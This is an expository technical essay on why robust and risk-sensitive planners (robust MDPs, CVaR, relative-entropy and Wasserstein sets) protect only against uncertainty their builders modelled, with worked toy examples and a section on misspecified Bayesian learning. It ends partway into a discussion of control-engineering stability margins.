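# Open-world novelty and the failure of uncertainty models fixed in advance

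## What it means to fix a model of uncertainty in advance

Planning under uncertainty, a branch of artificial intelligence and operations research, deals with agents (programs or machines) that have to act before they can know how their actions will turn out. For example, a stock-control program orders goods without knowing next week's demand, and a robot crosses a floor that may be slippery. Usually, the builders write down what may happen and how likely each outcome is, and a planning algorithm then computes the course of action that does best under that description. In most systems, the builders finish this description before the agent does anything. The agent may still learn as it acts, but only about which of the possibilities already in the description is the true one.

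An open world is a setting in which events fall outside the description fixed in advance. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, define the field by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because the designers did not anticipate the new conditions or the training data did not cover them. A fixed description works well for tax software and parcel-van routing, whose underlying assumptions change little, but less well for some other tasks.

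### The Markov decision process and the uncertainty set

The standard form of the description is the Markov decision process, which operations researchers began to use in the late 1940s and the 1950s for problems such as managing an inventory. It has a list of states (the situations the agent can be in), a list of actions, a reward for each step, a starting point and a transition model. The transition model is a table of numbers:

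P(s, a, s′) = the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

For each state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to an action or a probability distribution over actions. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor below one makes later rewards count for less.

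*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a toy example in which an agent in a starting state chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and the agent then returns to the start and chooses again. Suppose past records give an estimate of 0.9 for p. A planner that uses this estimate as its nominal model, or best guess, will choose the first action every time. If p is actually 0, that action always leads to the bad state, and the agent gets no reward.

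A robust planner replaces a single estimated model with an uncertainty set, a collection of models that are all plausible given the data. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) defines the set as the nominal model plus every valid model within a stated distance of it. Grand-Clément gives a simple version in which each transition probability may differ from its estimate by up to a small amount ε, and the builder can allow a larger ε for transitions with few observations.

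An agent can still gain a lot by learning when its set of models is fixed in advance. Suppose the set in the toy case holds two models, p = 0 and p = 1. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every round, which guarantees half of the best possible return. A policy with memory tosses a coin only in the first round, infers the true model from the state it reaches, and always reaches the good state from the second round onward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is about 4.74. The policy without memory guarantees about 2.37, and the policy with memory about 4.29.

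A set of models fixed in advance does not account for any model outside it. In both models here, p is constant over time. If p instead switches to the opposite value after the first round, the policy with memory goes to the bad state from then on, and its expected return is 0.45. The policy that tosses a coin does not depend on p staying constant, so its expected return is still 2.37.

The support of a model is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. A planner treats everything outside the support as impossible and does not prepare for it. Sometimes a transition has probability zero only because it never appeared in the records. An uncertainty set can help in this case. Under the ε rule, an estimate of 0 becomes a range from 0 to ε. But every model in the uncertainty set is still a distribution over the same list of states. If the agent reaches a state that is not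 on the list, no choice of ε helps, because the table has no column for that state.

### Why no model is complete

Researchers in logic-based AI found early on that they could not make the list long enough, and they divided the difficulty into two named problems.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must hold for an action to succeed. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many requirements the rule includes, anyone can think of another. The better-known example, which Ginsberg and Smith also credit to McCarthy in *Reasoning About Action II*, is starting a car. This requires fuel in the tank, a connected battery, intact wiring and no potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check for a potato, and an engineer couldn't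 list every similar obstacle.

The ramification problem is similar, but it concerns an action's consequences, which nobody can list in full. Ginsberg and Smith describe a room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. If a plant already stands on one duct and somebody moves a chest onto the other, the move changes the chest's position and also makes the room stuffy. Preconditions and consequences also interact. With a potato in the tailpipe, turning the key may do nothing, or it may blow the potato out, and a general rule about blocked exhausts does not determine which will happen.

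Ginsberg and Smith separate three difficulties within the qualification problem. The model's language may be unable to express a condition, writing down all the conditions may be infeasible, and checking them all before every action may take too much computation. Their method deals with the second and third difficulties. They expressly set aside the first, which matters most in an open world because a condition that the modelling language cannot express cannot be included in an uncertainty set either.

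McCarthy describes a listener who objects to every solution of a river-crossing puzzle and at one point suggests that a sea monster may swallow the boat. One possible response is to give the monster a very small probability. McCarthy answered that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle, with no monster and no convenient bridge, before they consider such things at all. They usually never set up a sample space (the list of outcomes that are assigned probabilities) that includes a monster. Improving the estimates for outcomes already on the list does not add the monster to it.

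Builders also have a statistical reason to leave things out of a model. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, summarizes learning theory as a rough proportion in which the error rate rises with the complexity of the model and falls with the amount of training data. A model of every aspect of the world would be extremely complex and would need an extremely large amount of data to fit, so even a builder who could list everything would have reason not to.

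### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model, and he distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertain matters that the agent's model represents, such as the value of p in the toy case, while unknown unknowns are matters the model does not represent at all.

The vocabulary is better known from Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, who at a news briefing in February 2002 described unknown unknowns as "the ones we don't know, we don't know". *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens with this passage. Rumsfeld was talking about what people know, whereas Dietterich's test is what the system's model contains. Every mechanic knows that a blocked exhaust stops an engine, but if the engineers left exhausts out of the model, the blockage is still an unknown unknown for the car.

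Dietterich used this division to describe the history of AI. From 1958 to 1984, in the period of the known knowns, researchers worked on theorem proving, planning in toy worlds of blocks, and checkers and chess. Any uncertainty came from unfinished computation, and a deeper search could resolve it. From about 1980, in the period of the known unknowns, they took on problems such as medical diagnosis, in which a program infers a hidden disease from symptoms and laboratory tests. They named the uncertain variables, defined a joint probability distribution over them, and updated it on what the program observed. In 2017 Dietterich still dated this period "to the present", though he believed that a third period, that of the unknown unknowns, had begun. He characterized the third period by algorithms that researchers had yet to develop, so this part of his account reads more like a research programme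 than a history.

He then sorted eight existing methods under the two headings, four to each. The known unknowns included robust optimization, which plans for a worst case, and conditional value at risk, which scores a plan by its worst fraction of outcomes.

### Novelty, rare events and friction

*Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (Defense Sciences Office, 2019), the call for proposals that opened a research program at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), defines novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". These assumptions are in the agent's model of its world, and that world may be as narrow as chess. Holder and colleagues give chess examples from the program's final classification: the board gains columns, or a player who captures a piece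 also loses one.

A model fixed in advance can include rare events. Chess programs regularly encounter positions that no one has ever reached before, but the rules generate every one of them, so the model already contains them. It also contains a one-in-a-million breakdown if that breakdown has its own entry in the transition table. The planner can insure against the breakdown or accept the risk, and more data will improve the estimate of its probability. Past data may not help in this way with novel events. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) takes from economics the idea of an open system, in which new events appear unexpectedly and nobody can establish a statistical relationship between them and past events.

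DARPA's wording implies that novelty is relative to a model, so the potato is a rare event for a car whose model includes it and a novelty for a car whose model does not. It also implies that a novelty need not involve a new outcome. In the toy case, the model lists both the good state and the bad state from the start, but its assumption that p stays constant fails when p switches.

The Defense Sciences Office justified the program by describing military operations as typically full of novel situations. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described much the same problem in *On War*, published in 1832 after his death. Book I, chapter 7 covers friction, the many small accidents and difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. Everything in war is very simple, he wrote, but the simplest thing is difficult. Fog hides the enemy, rain delays a battalion, and the force falls well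 short of its plan. Any staff officer can name fog and rain beforehand, but Clausewitz held that the effects of friction cannot be measured because it is everywhere in contact with chance.

### Does a robust plan protect only against what its designers thought of?

The case for yes starts with the guarantee, which covers only the models in the uncertainty set. In the toy case, the policy with memory was optimal over its set, but one change outside the set reduced its return by about nine tenths. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning as a whole largely overlooks robustness to a qualitatively unknown future. ("Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risks with calculable odds from uncertainty without them.) An intelligent opponent makes the problem worse, because he has a reason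 to look for whatever the defender left out. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine-learning systems, notes that defenders who model attacks are relying on known unknowns, and that unknown unknowns are unpredictable.

Arguably, a model fixed in advance need not list every cause of failure, because a transition table records only outcomes. A driver who allows for one failed start in twenty and carries taxi fare is protected against a potato in the tailpipe even if he never thought of one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a formal example. An agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine, and an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets the odds at every step. The agent is given only a range for each arm: the first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability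 between 0.4 and 0.8. It plans for the worst case, so it chooses the second arm, and keeps choosing it even if the first keeps paying more. The agent needs no description of the mechanism, but someone must supply the ranges, and the guarantee would fail if the mechanism lowered the second arm's probability to 0.1.

Experiments give some support to the answer no. Holder and colleagues report that in DARPA's program, which ran from 2019 to 2023, some agents that could not adapt still maintained their performance after a hidden change, because their methods did not depend on the details of the novelty. The coin-tosser is a simple example of such an agent. It also shows the drawback, since it gives up half of the attainable return in every round, including those in which nothing has changed.

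Much therefore depends on how often real-world changes only shift the odds among outcomes already in the table, and how often they introduce an outcome the table doesn't include.

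## Working out what a robust or risk-sensitive plan is protected against

A robust plan guarantees a level of performance under every model in its uncertainty set. To interpret the guarantee, a reader needs to know which models the set contains, why the true model should be among them, and whether the model may change while the agent acts. A risk-sensitive plan has no stated uncertainty set, but for conditional value at risk, a proof that the plan is equivalent to a robust one shows exactly which errors the plan covers.

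### The robust planning problem

Let R(π, P) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π when the true transition model is P, and let U be the uncertainty set. The robust planning problem is:

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

Researchers often interpret this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the model in U under which that policy does worst. The adversary is only a way to compute the worst case, so the method does not assume that the environment is hostile.

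In the earlier example, the agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to the good state with probability p, and the estimate of p from past records is 0.9. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, U contains every p from 0.8 to 1. The best robust policy always takes the first action, and its worst case is p = 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy guarantees a return of at least 3.79 for any p in U, and it earns 4.26 if the estimate is right. If p is 0.5, it earns only 2.37, because 0.5 is outside U and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

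Builders usually derive the set U from data. According to Grand-Clément, if U contains the true model with a probability of at least 95 percent, the plan achieves its guaranteed return with at least that probability. This rule assumes that a single constant model produced the records and still holds when the agent acts, so it gives no guarantee if the model changes. More data can even reduce the plan's protection against change. The usual 95 percent interval around an estimate of 0.9 extends about 0.06 to either side with 100 observations, but only about 0.006 with 10,000. The narrower interval describes the past more precisely, but a planner that uses it guards against much smaller departures from the past.

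To find the best policy, planning algorithms compute a value v(s) for each state, which is the total reward that the agent can secure from s onward. In an ordinary Markov decision process, these values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

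v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over the next state after action a in state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The standard references are Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both from 2005, although Grand-Clément traces the problem back to 1973.

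A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. When the set allows each probability to vary by ε, the program finds the inner minimum by sorting the next states by value and moving as much probability as it can from the best to the worst. In the toy case, this moves 0.1 from the good state to the bad one. The value of the starting state is 0.72 after two rounds and 1.30 after four, and approaches 3.79.

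### Why planners assume rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set U is rectangular, meaning the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Formally, U is a Cartesian product of smaller sets. An s-rectangular set has one factor for each state, and an (s, a)-rectangular set has one for each state-action pair.

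Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a drone flies to a village and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way home. A rectangular set drops this link, so the adversary can choose a headwind for both legs. The guarantee still holds for every real wind, because the rectangular set contains all the original models. But the planner also prepares for a combination that cannot occur, so it may reject a good plan.

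Builders accept this because the alternative is often too hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for a general set, even finding the worst case of one given policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. With a rectangular set, the adversary's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are choices of model, and standard algorithms can solve it. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports a program that solves robust problems with a million states in under a minute.

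The guarantee can depend heavily on the type of rectangularity. When the toy set contained only p = 0 and p = 1, one of the two actions always led to the good state, so a coin toss in every round guaranteed half of the best return. An (s, a)-rectangular version lets the adversary choose p separately for each action. The set then includes a model in which both actions lead to the bad state, so no policy can guarantee a return above zero.

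Some researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary may depart from the nominal model at most k times along a trajectory. The planner adds the number of past departures to the state and solves a larger problem of the usual kind. Grand-Clément points out that the agent must count these departures, although it normally observes only states and not the probabilities behind them. It could recognize a departure if it reached a state that the nominal model rules out.

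A guarantee may also depend on whether the model can change during the run. The coin-tossing policy with memory in the toy case relied on a constant p and failed when p switched. For many rectangular sets, such changes make no difference. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove, for total reward and long-run average reward, that if the same outcomes are possible under every model in the set, an adversary that changes the model at every step can do no more damage than one that picks a single model at the start. A robust plan of this kind is therefore protected against repeated, unannounced changes, as long as every new model is in the set.

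Grand-Clément's main theorem is that if U is s-rectangular, closed and convex (any mixture of two models in U is also in U), the best robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for one particular model in U. In the toy case with the range from 0.8 to 1, that model is p = 0.8. Robust planning thus amounts to finding the most damaging model in U and planning optimally for it.

### Conditional value at risk

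Risk-sensitive planning starts from one model and changes how the planner scores the results. According to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Howard and Matheson were the first to study it for Markov decision processes, in 1972. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is now widely used in finance and engineering. For a cost such as hours of travel, CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the largest cost the model allows.

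In an invented example, a convoy can take a short road or a long road, and its planner models the travel times as follows.

| Road | Usual time | Slow time | Mean | Average of the worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 h (probability 0.9) | 12 h (probability 0.1) | 4.8 h | 12 h |
| Long | 6 h (probability 0.95) | 9 h (probability 0.05) | 6.15 h | 7.5 h |

The short road has the lower mean travel time, but its worst 10 percent of trips all take 12 hours. On the long road, half of the worst 10 percent take 9 hours and half take 6, for an average of 7.5 hours. A planner that minimizes CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore picks the long road, as it would at any α below 0.325, the level at which the two roads have equal CVaR.

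CVaR also has a second definition, known as its dual form, which describes it as a worst case:

CVaR at level α = max over ξ of E[ ξZ ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ ξ ] = 1

Z is the cost, E is the average under the nominal model, and ξ assigns a factor to each outcome. An adversary may thus multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the new probabilities add up to one. At α = 0.1, the limit is a factor of ten. On the short road, the adversary can raise the probability of a 12-hour trip from 0.1 to 1. On the long road, it can raise the probability of a 9-hour trip only from 0.05 to 0.5, which leaves a 0.5 probability of a 6-hour trip. The average times are then 12 and 7.5 hours, the same as before.

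### A budget of multiplicative errors

CVaR is harder to compute over a sequence of decisions, because the usual Bellman equations fail. A journey with a terrible first leg may be among the worst tenth of journeys whatever happens afterwards, so the worst tenth of journeys is not made up of the worst tenth of each leg. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) handles this by adding a second variable to the state, the level of risk that applies to the rest of the journey. The method builds on an earlier decomposition of CVaR by Pflug and Pichler.

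Chow and colleagues also prove that minimizing CVaR is equivalent to a form of robust planning. Suppose an adversary may multiply each transition probability by a factor δ, provided that the probabilities at each step still add up to one and that the factors along every trajectory satisfy:

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

The highest expected total cost that this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost at α = 1/η. A trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary's factors multiply into a single factor on the whole trajectory. That factor lies between 0 and η and averages to one under the nominal model, which are the conditions in the dual form of CVaR.

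The limit η works like a budget, which is 10 at α = 0.1. If the adversary makes a bad first step four times as likely, it has a factor of 2.5 left for the rest of that trajectory, which corresponds to a risk level of 0.4. If it uses the full factor of 10 on the first step, the remaining risk level is 1, and the planner minimizes the mean from then on. If the adversary instead halves the probability of a good first step, the budget grows to 20 for the trajectories that begin with that step.

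A rectangular set limits the adversary at each step but not across steps. An adversary that may double a probability at each of ten steps can make the worst trajectory 1,024 times as likely, whereas a budget of 10 allows only three doublings. Chow and colleagues therefore describe their version as much less conservative. They also cite Osogami's 2012 result that applying a suitable risk measure afresh at every step, instead of once to the total, makes the problem equivalent to a robust one with a rectangular set. A reader who learns that a plan "uses CVaR" should therefore check whether the planner applies it to the total cost or to each step.

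### Outcomes with probability zero

Chow and colleagues present the equivalence as robustness to modelling errors, but it covers only errors that multiply a probability already in the nominal model. CVaR protects against underestimating a listed danger by a factor of up to 1/α, so at α = 0.1 an outcome's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.01. An outcome with probability zero stays at zero whatever the factor, so CVaR does not protect against a danger the model leaves out. This is true even at α = 0, the most cautious setting, where their Bellman equation considers only next states with a nominal probability above zero when it takes the worst case.

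Sets based on relative entropy have the same limit. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a model P is from the nominal model Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(s′) × log( P(s′) / Q(s′) )

A builder includes every P for which D is at most some radius. If Q gives an outcome a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.01 and scaling down the rest gives a D of about 0.014 (with natural logarithms). If Q gives the outcome zero probability, any increase makes D infinite because the formula divides by zero, so no finite radius includes the new model. If P and Q are swapped in the formula, D can stay finite when P adds an outcome, so a reader should check which version the builder used.

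Some algorithms require fixed support. Meggendorfer and colleagues' Constant-Support Assumption requires that, for each state and action, all distributions in the uncertainty set have the same support. The builder therefore knows every possible next state and is unsure only about the probabilities. They consider this natural for systems whose behaviour is generally known, and it allows their program to bound the error in its answer at any time.

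They also give an example of what can go wrong without the assumption. From a starting state, a process reaches a goal with probability p and a dead end with probability p², and otherwise it stays where it is and tries again. If p is above zero, the process eventually leaves and ends at the goal with probability 1/(1 + p), which is almost 1 when p is tiny. If p is zero, it never leaves, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0. Modelling a very unlikely transition as impossible can therefore completely change the long-run result, even though the two models are almost identical over a single step.

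Some sets include models that give positive probability to outcomes the nominal model gives zero. The ε rule allows this, but only for states on the model's list. Another approach, optimal transport, uses the distance between outcomes instead of comparing their probabilities. Its best-known form is the Wasserstein distance. If each model is a pile of sand spread over the possible outcomes, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves. A Wasserstein set contains every model within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the nominal one.

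Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) note in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that uncertainty sets defined by a distance between states can include outcomes that the nominal model rules out, and that builders can state the size of these sets as a shift in the state itself. For example, a robot's position may be up to two centimetres from the prediction. However, the builder has to choose the state variables, the distance and the radius. If a change affects something that is not a state variable, the set covers it only through its effect on the state variables.

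### The demolished bridge

Suppose somebody has demolished a bridge on the convoy's long road, and the detour makes the trip take 30 hours. The planner's model does not include this outcome. At every α, the cautious planner's score for the long road is at most 9 hours, so no choice of α would have protected the convoy against this delay. For all α below 0.325, the cautious planner sends the convoy to the broken bridge, whereas a planner that minimizes the mean sends it down the short road, where it arrives in 4 or 12 hours.

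The risk measure carries no information about where an unmodelled event will occur. If the broken bridge had been on the short road, the cautious planner would have had the better result, so the example does not show that caution is harmful in general. However, an opponent who expects a cautious convoy has a reason to target the bridge on the long road.

A relative-entropy set would not have included the 30-hour trip either. A Wasserstein set can include it if the state is the travel time and distance is measured in hours. With a radius of 1 hour, the adversary can add an hour to each road's mean, giving 5.8 and 7.15 hours. If the planner uses the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, the adversary can apply the whole shift to that tenth, which adds 10 hours to each average and gives 22 and 17.5. Under either criterion, both roads gain the same number of hours, so their order doesn't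 change. A radius of 23.85 hours would be large enough to include the case where the long road always takes 30 hours. The guarantee would then cover that case, but the planner would still choose the same road.

Under the 10 percent measure, the convoy would switch to the short road if the long road's radius were more than 0.45 hours larger than the short road's. But the builder would need a reason to trust the long road less, such as a report of enemy engineers nearby, and the protection would then come from that report.

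A builder could also measure distance in metres on a map instead of in hours. A convoy stuck on the near bank is perhaps a hundred metres from one that has crossed, so a radius of a hundred metres would include a model in which the crossing always fails. The same radius would also let the adversary block every other short crossing on both roads. Whether a Wasserstein set of reasonable size includes failure of the bridge crossing therefore depends on the distance measure, which the builder probably chose for other reasons.

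Even a builder who had thought of the bridge might not have changed the plan. Suppose the model had given the 30-hour trip a small probability and lowered the probability of the 6-hour trips by the same amount. At α = 0.1, the planner would still choose the long road unless the probability of the 30-hour trip exceeded about 1.9 percent. At 0.1 percent, the long road's score would rise only from 7.5 to 7.74 hours. A pure worst-case planner would switch roads at any probability above zero, but it would also avoid any road for which someone had listed a sufficiently bad event.

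### How robust plans perform outside their sets

A guarantee holds only within the uncertainty set, but performance may decline only gradually outside it. In the toy case, the policy that guarantees 3.79 for p between 0.8 and 1 still earns 3.32 when p is 0.7, and it does better than a coin toss as long as p is above 0.5. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well a robust plan performs under changes outside its set.

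Chow and colleagues ran such an experiment, although they did not describe it as a test outside the set. A simulated vehicle crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. At each step, it moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05. Each move costs 1, and hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the mission. On one map, they computed a policy that minimizes mean cost and another that minimizes CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

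The policy that minimized the mean failed in more than 120 of the 400 runs, and the cautious policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average cost was about 4 percent higher (18.88 versus 18.14).

The moved obstacles appear to lie outside the set in the equivalence proof. On the original map, a vehicle that enters a free cell has no chance of a collision. Once an obstacle has moved into that cell, a collision is certain, and multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero. The cautious policy had no guarantee against this change but still performed very well, probably because the vehicle's own random slips had already made the cells beside an obstacle dangerous, so the policy kept the vehicle away from them. An obstacle that moves one cell closer has much the same effect as a vehicle that slips one cell towards it. A new obstacle in open ground, far from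 the original ones, would be a harder test, since the original map had no danger there for the cautious policy to avoid.

Herremans and colleagues tested a set based on optimal transport. They first trained agents without disturbances in two standard simulated tasks: Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, and Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward. During training, each agent also learned a model that predicts the next state. The robust method is used only when the agent acts. At each step, the agent uses the model to look several steps ahead. For each predicted state, a search finds the shift within a fixed radius that most reduces the expected future reward, and the agent picks its action assuming these shifts will happen.

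The researchers then changed the physics, altering torso mass and friction in Hopper, and the arm's damping and gear ratio in Reacher. They took the Hopper changes from an earlier study to avoid picking disturbances that suited their method. They trained each agent from five random starts and averaged the results of each run over 20 episodes. The robust method lost less performance than the original agent in every case, including when two properties changed at once. A version that looked ahead without the harmful shifts often gave no benefit, though in Reacher looking ahead alone accounted for a good part of the gain.

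The set for these agents specified only that the next state could differ from the prediction. It didn't list causes such as a heavier torso or a worn gear, but altered physics shows up as a difference in the next state. This supports the view that a builder can cover many causes without naming them if the set describes their effects. However, the method has no formal guarantee more than one step ahead, even inside its set, because it uses future rewards that the agent learned in the undisturbed environment.

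The gains also depended on two settings. In Hopper, performance under a changed torso mass was stable for set radii from 0.045 to 0.075 but fell at 0.12, so a larger set was not always better. In Reacher, the agent had to stop looking ahead wherever several copies of its learned model disagreed. Without this rule, the robust method did worse than the original agent because it relied on predictions about situations the model had never learned.

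The disturbances in both experiments left the original list of states unchanged. A moving obstacle is still an obstacle, and a hopper with a heavier torso has the same joints and possible positions. The results are good evidence that caution can protect against unlisted causes with familiar effects, but they do not show how these agents would handle an effect that their state variables cannot represent.

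## Recognizing what a wrong model does to learning and control

A robust planner takes its set of models as given, but many agents also update their beliefs on what they observe. Data only help such an agent choose among the models its builder listed, so more data can't correct the list if the true model is missing from it. Statisticians call this condition misspecification.

### A fair coin and two wrong models

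Suppose an agent watches somebody toss a fair coin, and its builder allowed only two models: the probability of heads is 0.3, or it is 0.6. The agent starts with even odds between them. After each toss, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to the result. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and a tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. On a logarithmic scale these factors add up:

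expected change in log-odds per toss = ½ ln(0.6/0.3) + ½ ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.067

After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the log-odds are about 6.7, so the agent favours a false model at roughly 800 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1. About 14 percent of 100-toss runs contain 44 heads or fewer and so favour the 0.3 model instead, but fewer than one in 2,000 runs of 1,000 tosses favour it.

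The error leads the agent to make losing bets. If a ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar on heads, the agent expects to gain 5 cents per ticket but loses 5 cents on average, and it becomes more confident in the bet as it sees more tosses.

Relative entropy, the measure of distance between models from the last section, explains why the agent comes to favor the 0.6 model. The distance from the fair coin is 0.020 to the 0.6 model and 0.087 to the 0.3 model. The difference, 0.067, is the amount by which the log-odds grow per toss. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior (the agent's beliefs after seeing the data) concentrates on the models nearest the truth by this measure, even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional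 Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe, and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

Berk showed that when several models are equally near the truth, the posterior need not converge. If the coin-watching agent allowed 0.4 and 0.6 instead, each head would add 0.41 to the log-odds and each tail would subtract the same amount, so the log-odds would wander at random. After 100 tosses they would typically be about 4 away from zero, which means odds of more than 50 to 1 for one model or the other. Over a long enough run, the favored model would change repeatedly. Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single model.

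When an agent's own actions determine what it sees, a wrong model can keep those actions from ever settling. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point this out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, where an agent acts, observes a consequence and updates by Bayes' rule in every period. For example, a hypothetical driver chooses daily between roads A and B using two models. The first gives delay probabilities of 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B, and the second gives 0.6 and 0.5. The real probabilities are 0.5 and 0.42. While he takes A, the delays favour the second model, under which B is better, and while he takes B, they favour the first, under which A is better. He therefore keeps switching for ever, although B is always the better road.

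### Missing the best model on the list

Sometimes the nearest model is good enough. For example, a straight line can give good predictions even when the model is wrong about the noise. But Bayesian learning can still fail to find that line, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed in simulation.

The researchers' program predicts a number Y from a list of input variables. It averages over many linear models, from one with no inputs to one with the first 50 or 100, and all of them assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This assumption is true in the control experiment, where Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the main experiment, the researchers toss a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, all inputs and Y are zero, and if it lands tails, the point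 follows the same rule as before but with noise variance 1/20. The average variance is still 1/40, and the four-input model with the correct coefficients is still the best on the list by every measure the researchers consider.

When the constant-noise assumption held, standard Bayesian averaging did very well, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. In the main experiment, where the assumption failed, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, predictions were poor, and the predicted errors were smaller than the actual ones. Bayesian averaging recovered only at very large sample sizes, and much later with a maximum of 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs.

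The points at zero cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the correct line. Bayes' rule evaluates a mixture of models by its logarithmic score, which improves as the mixture assigns higher probability to the observed values. Under misspecification, a mixture of many poor models can get a better logarithmic score than the best single model, even though the mixture's predictions of Y have larger squared errors.

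The repair is to let the data count for less. The researchers raise the likelihood (the probability that a model gives to the data) to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With a learning rate of η = 1, the agent does ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 it learns nothing. SafeBayes tries 25 values of η between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, forms a posterior from the earlier points, and records the average loss on the next point for models drawn at random from that posterior. It then keeps the η with the lowest total loss. Ordinary Bayesian selection would instead score the predictions of the whole posterior mixture, but this picks a rate near 1, which does not help. Randomly drawn models do badly when the posterior is spread over models that disagree, so SafeBayes favours rates at which the posterior is concentrated.

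SafeBayes found the four-input model quickly in both experiments. It needed about twice as many points in the main experiment as in the control to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. When the constant-noise assumption held, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a smaller demonstration with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4. The researchers call their main set-up deliberately nasty and leave open how often real data behave this way.

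A lower learning rate helps an agent find the best model on its list, but it does not add models to the list. With η fixed at 0.4, the coin-watching agent would favour the 0.6 model at about 14 to 1 after 100 tosses, instead of 800 to 1, but would still reach 800 to 1 after 250 tosses.

### Two warnings from control engineering

Control engineers had met the same problem, since a wrong model can make a machine shake itself apart. They judge a feedback controller partly by its stability margins, which measure how far the real system's strength of response (gain) or timing (phase) can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable.

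The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, a standard design, is optimal for a linear system with random disturbances and noisy measurements. A filter estimates the system's state, and the controller acts on the estimate. If the controller could measure the full state directly, the loop would be guaranteed to stay stable if the gain halved or if the phase shifted by up to 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that there are no guaranteed stability margins once the filter is in the loop.

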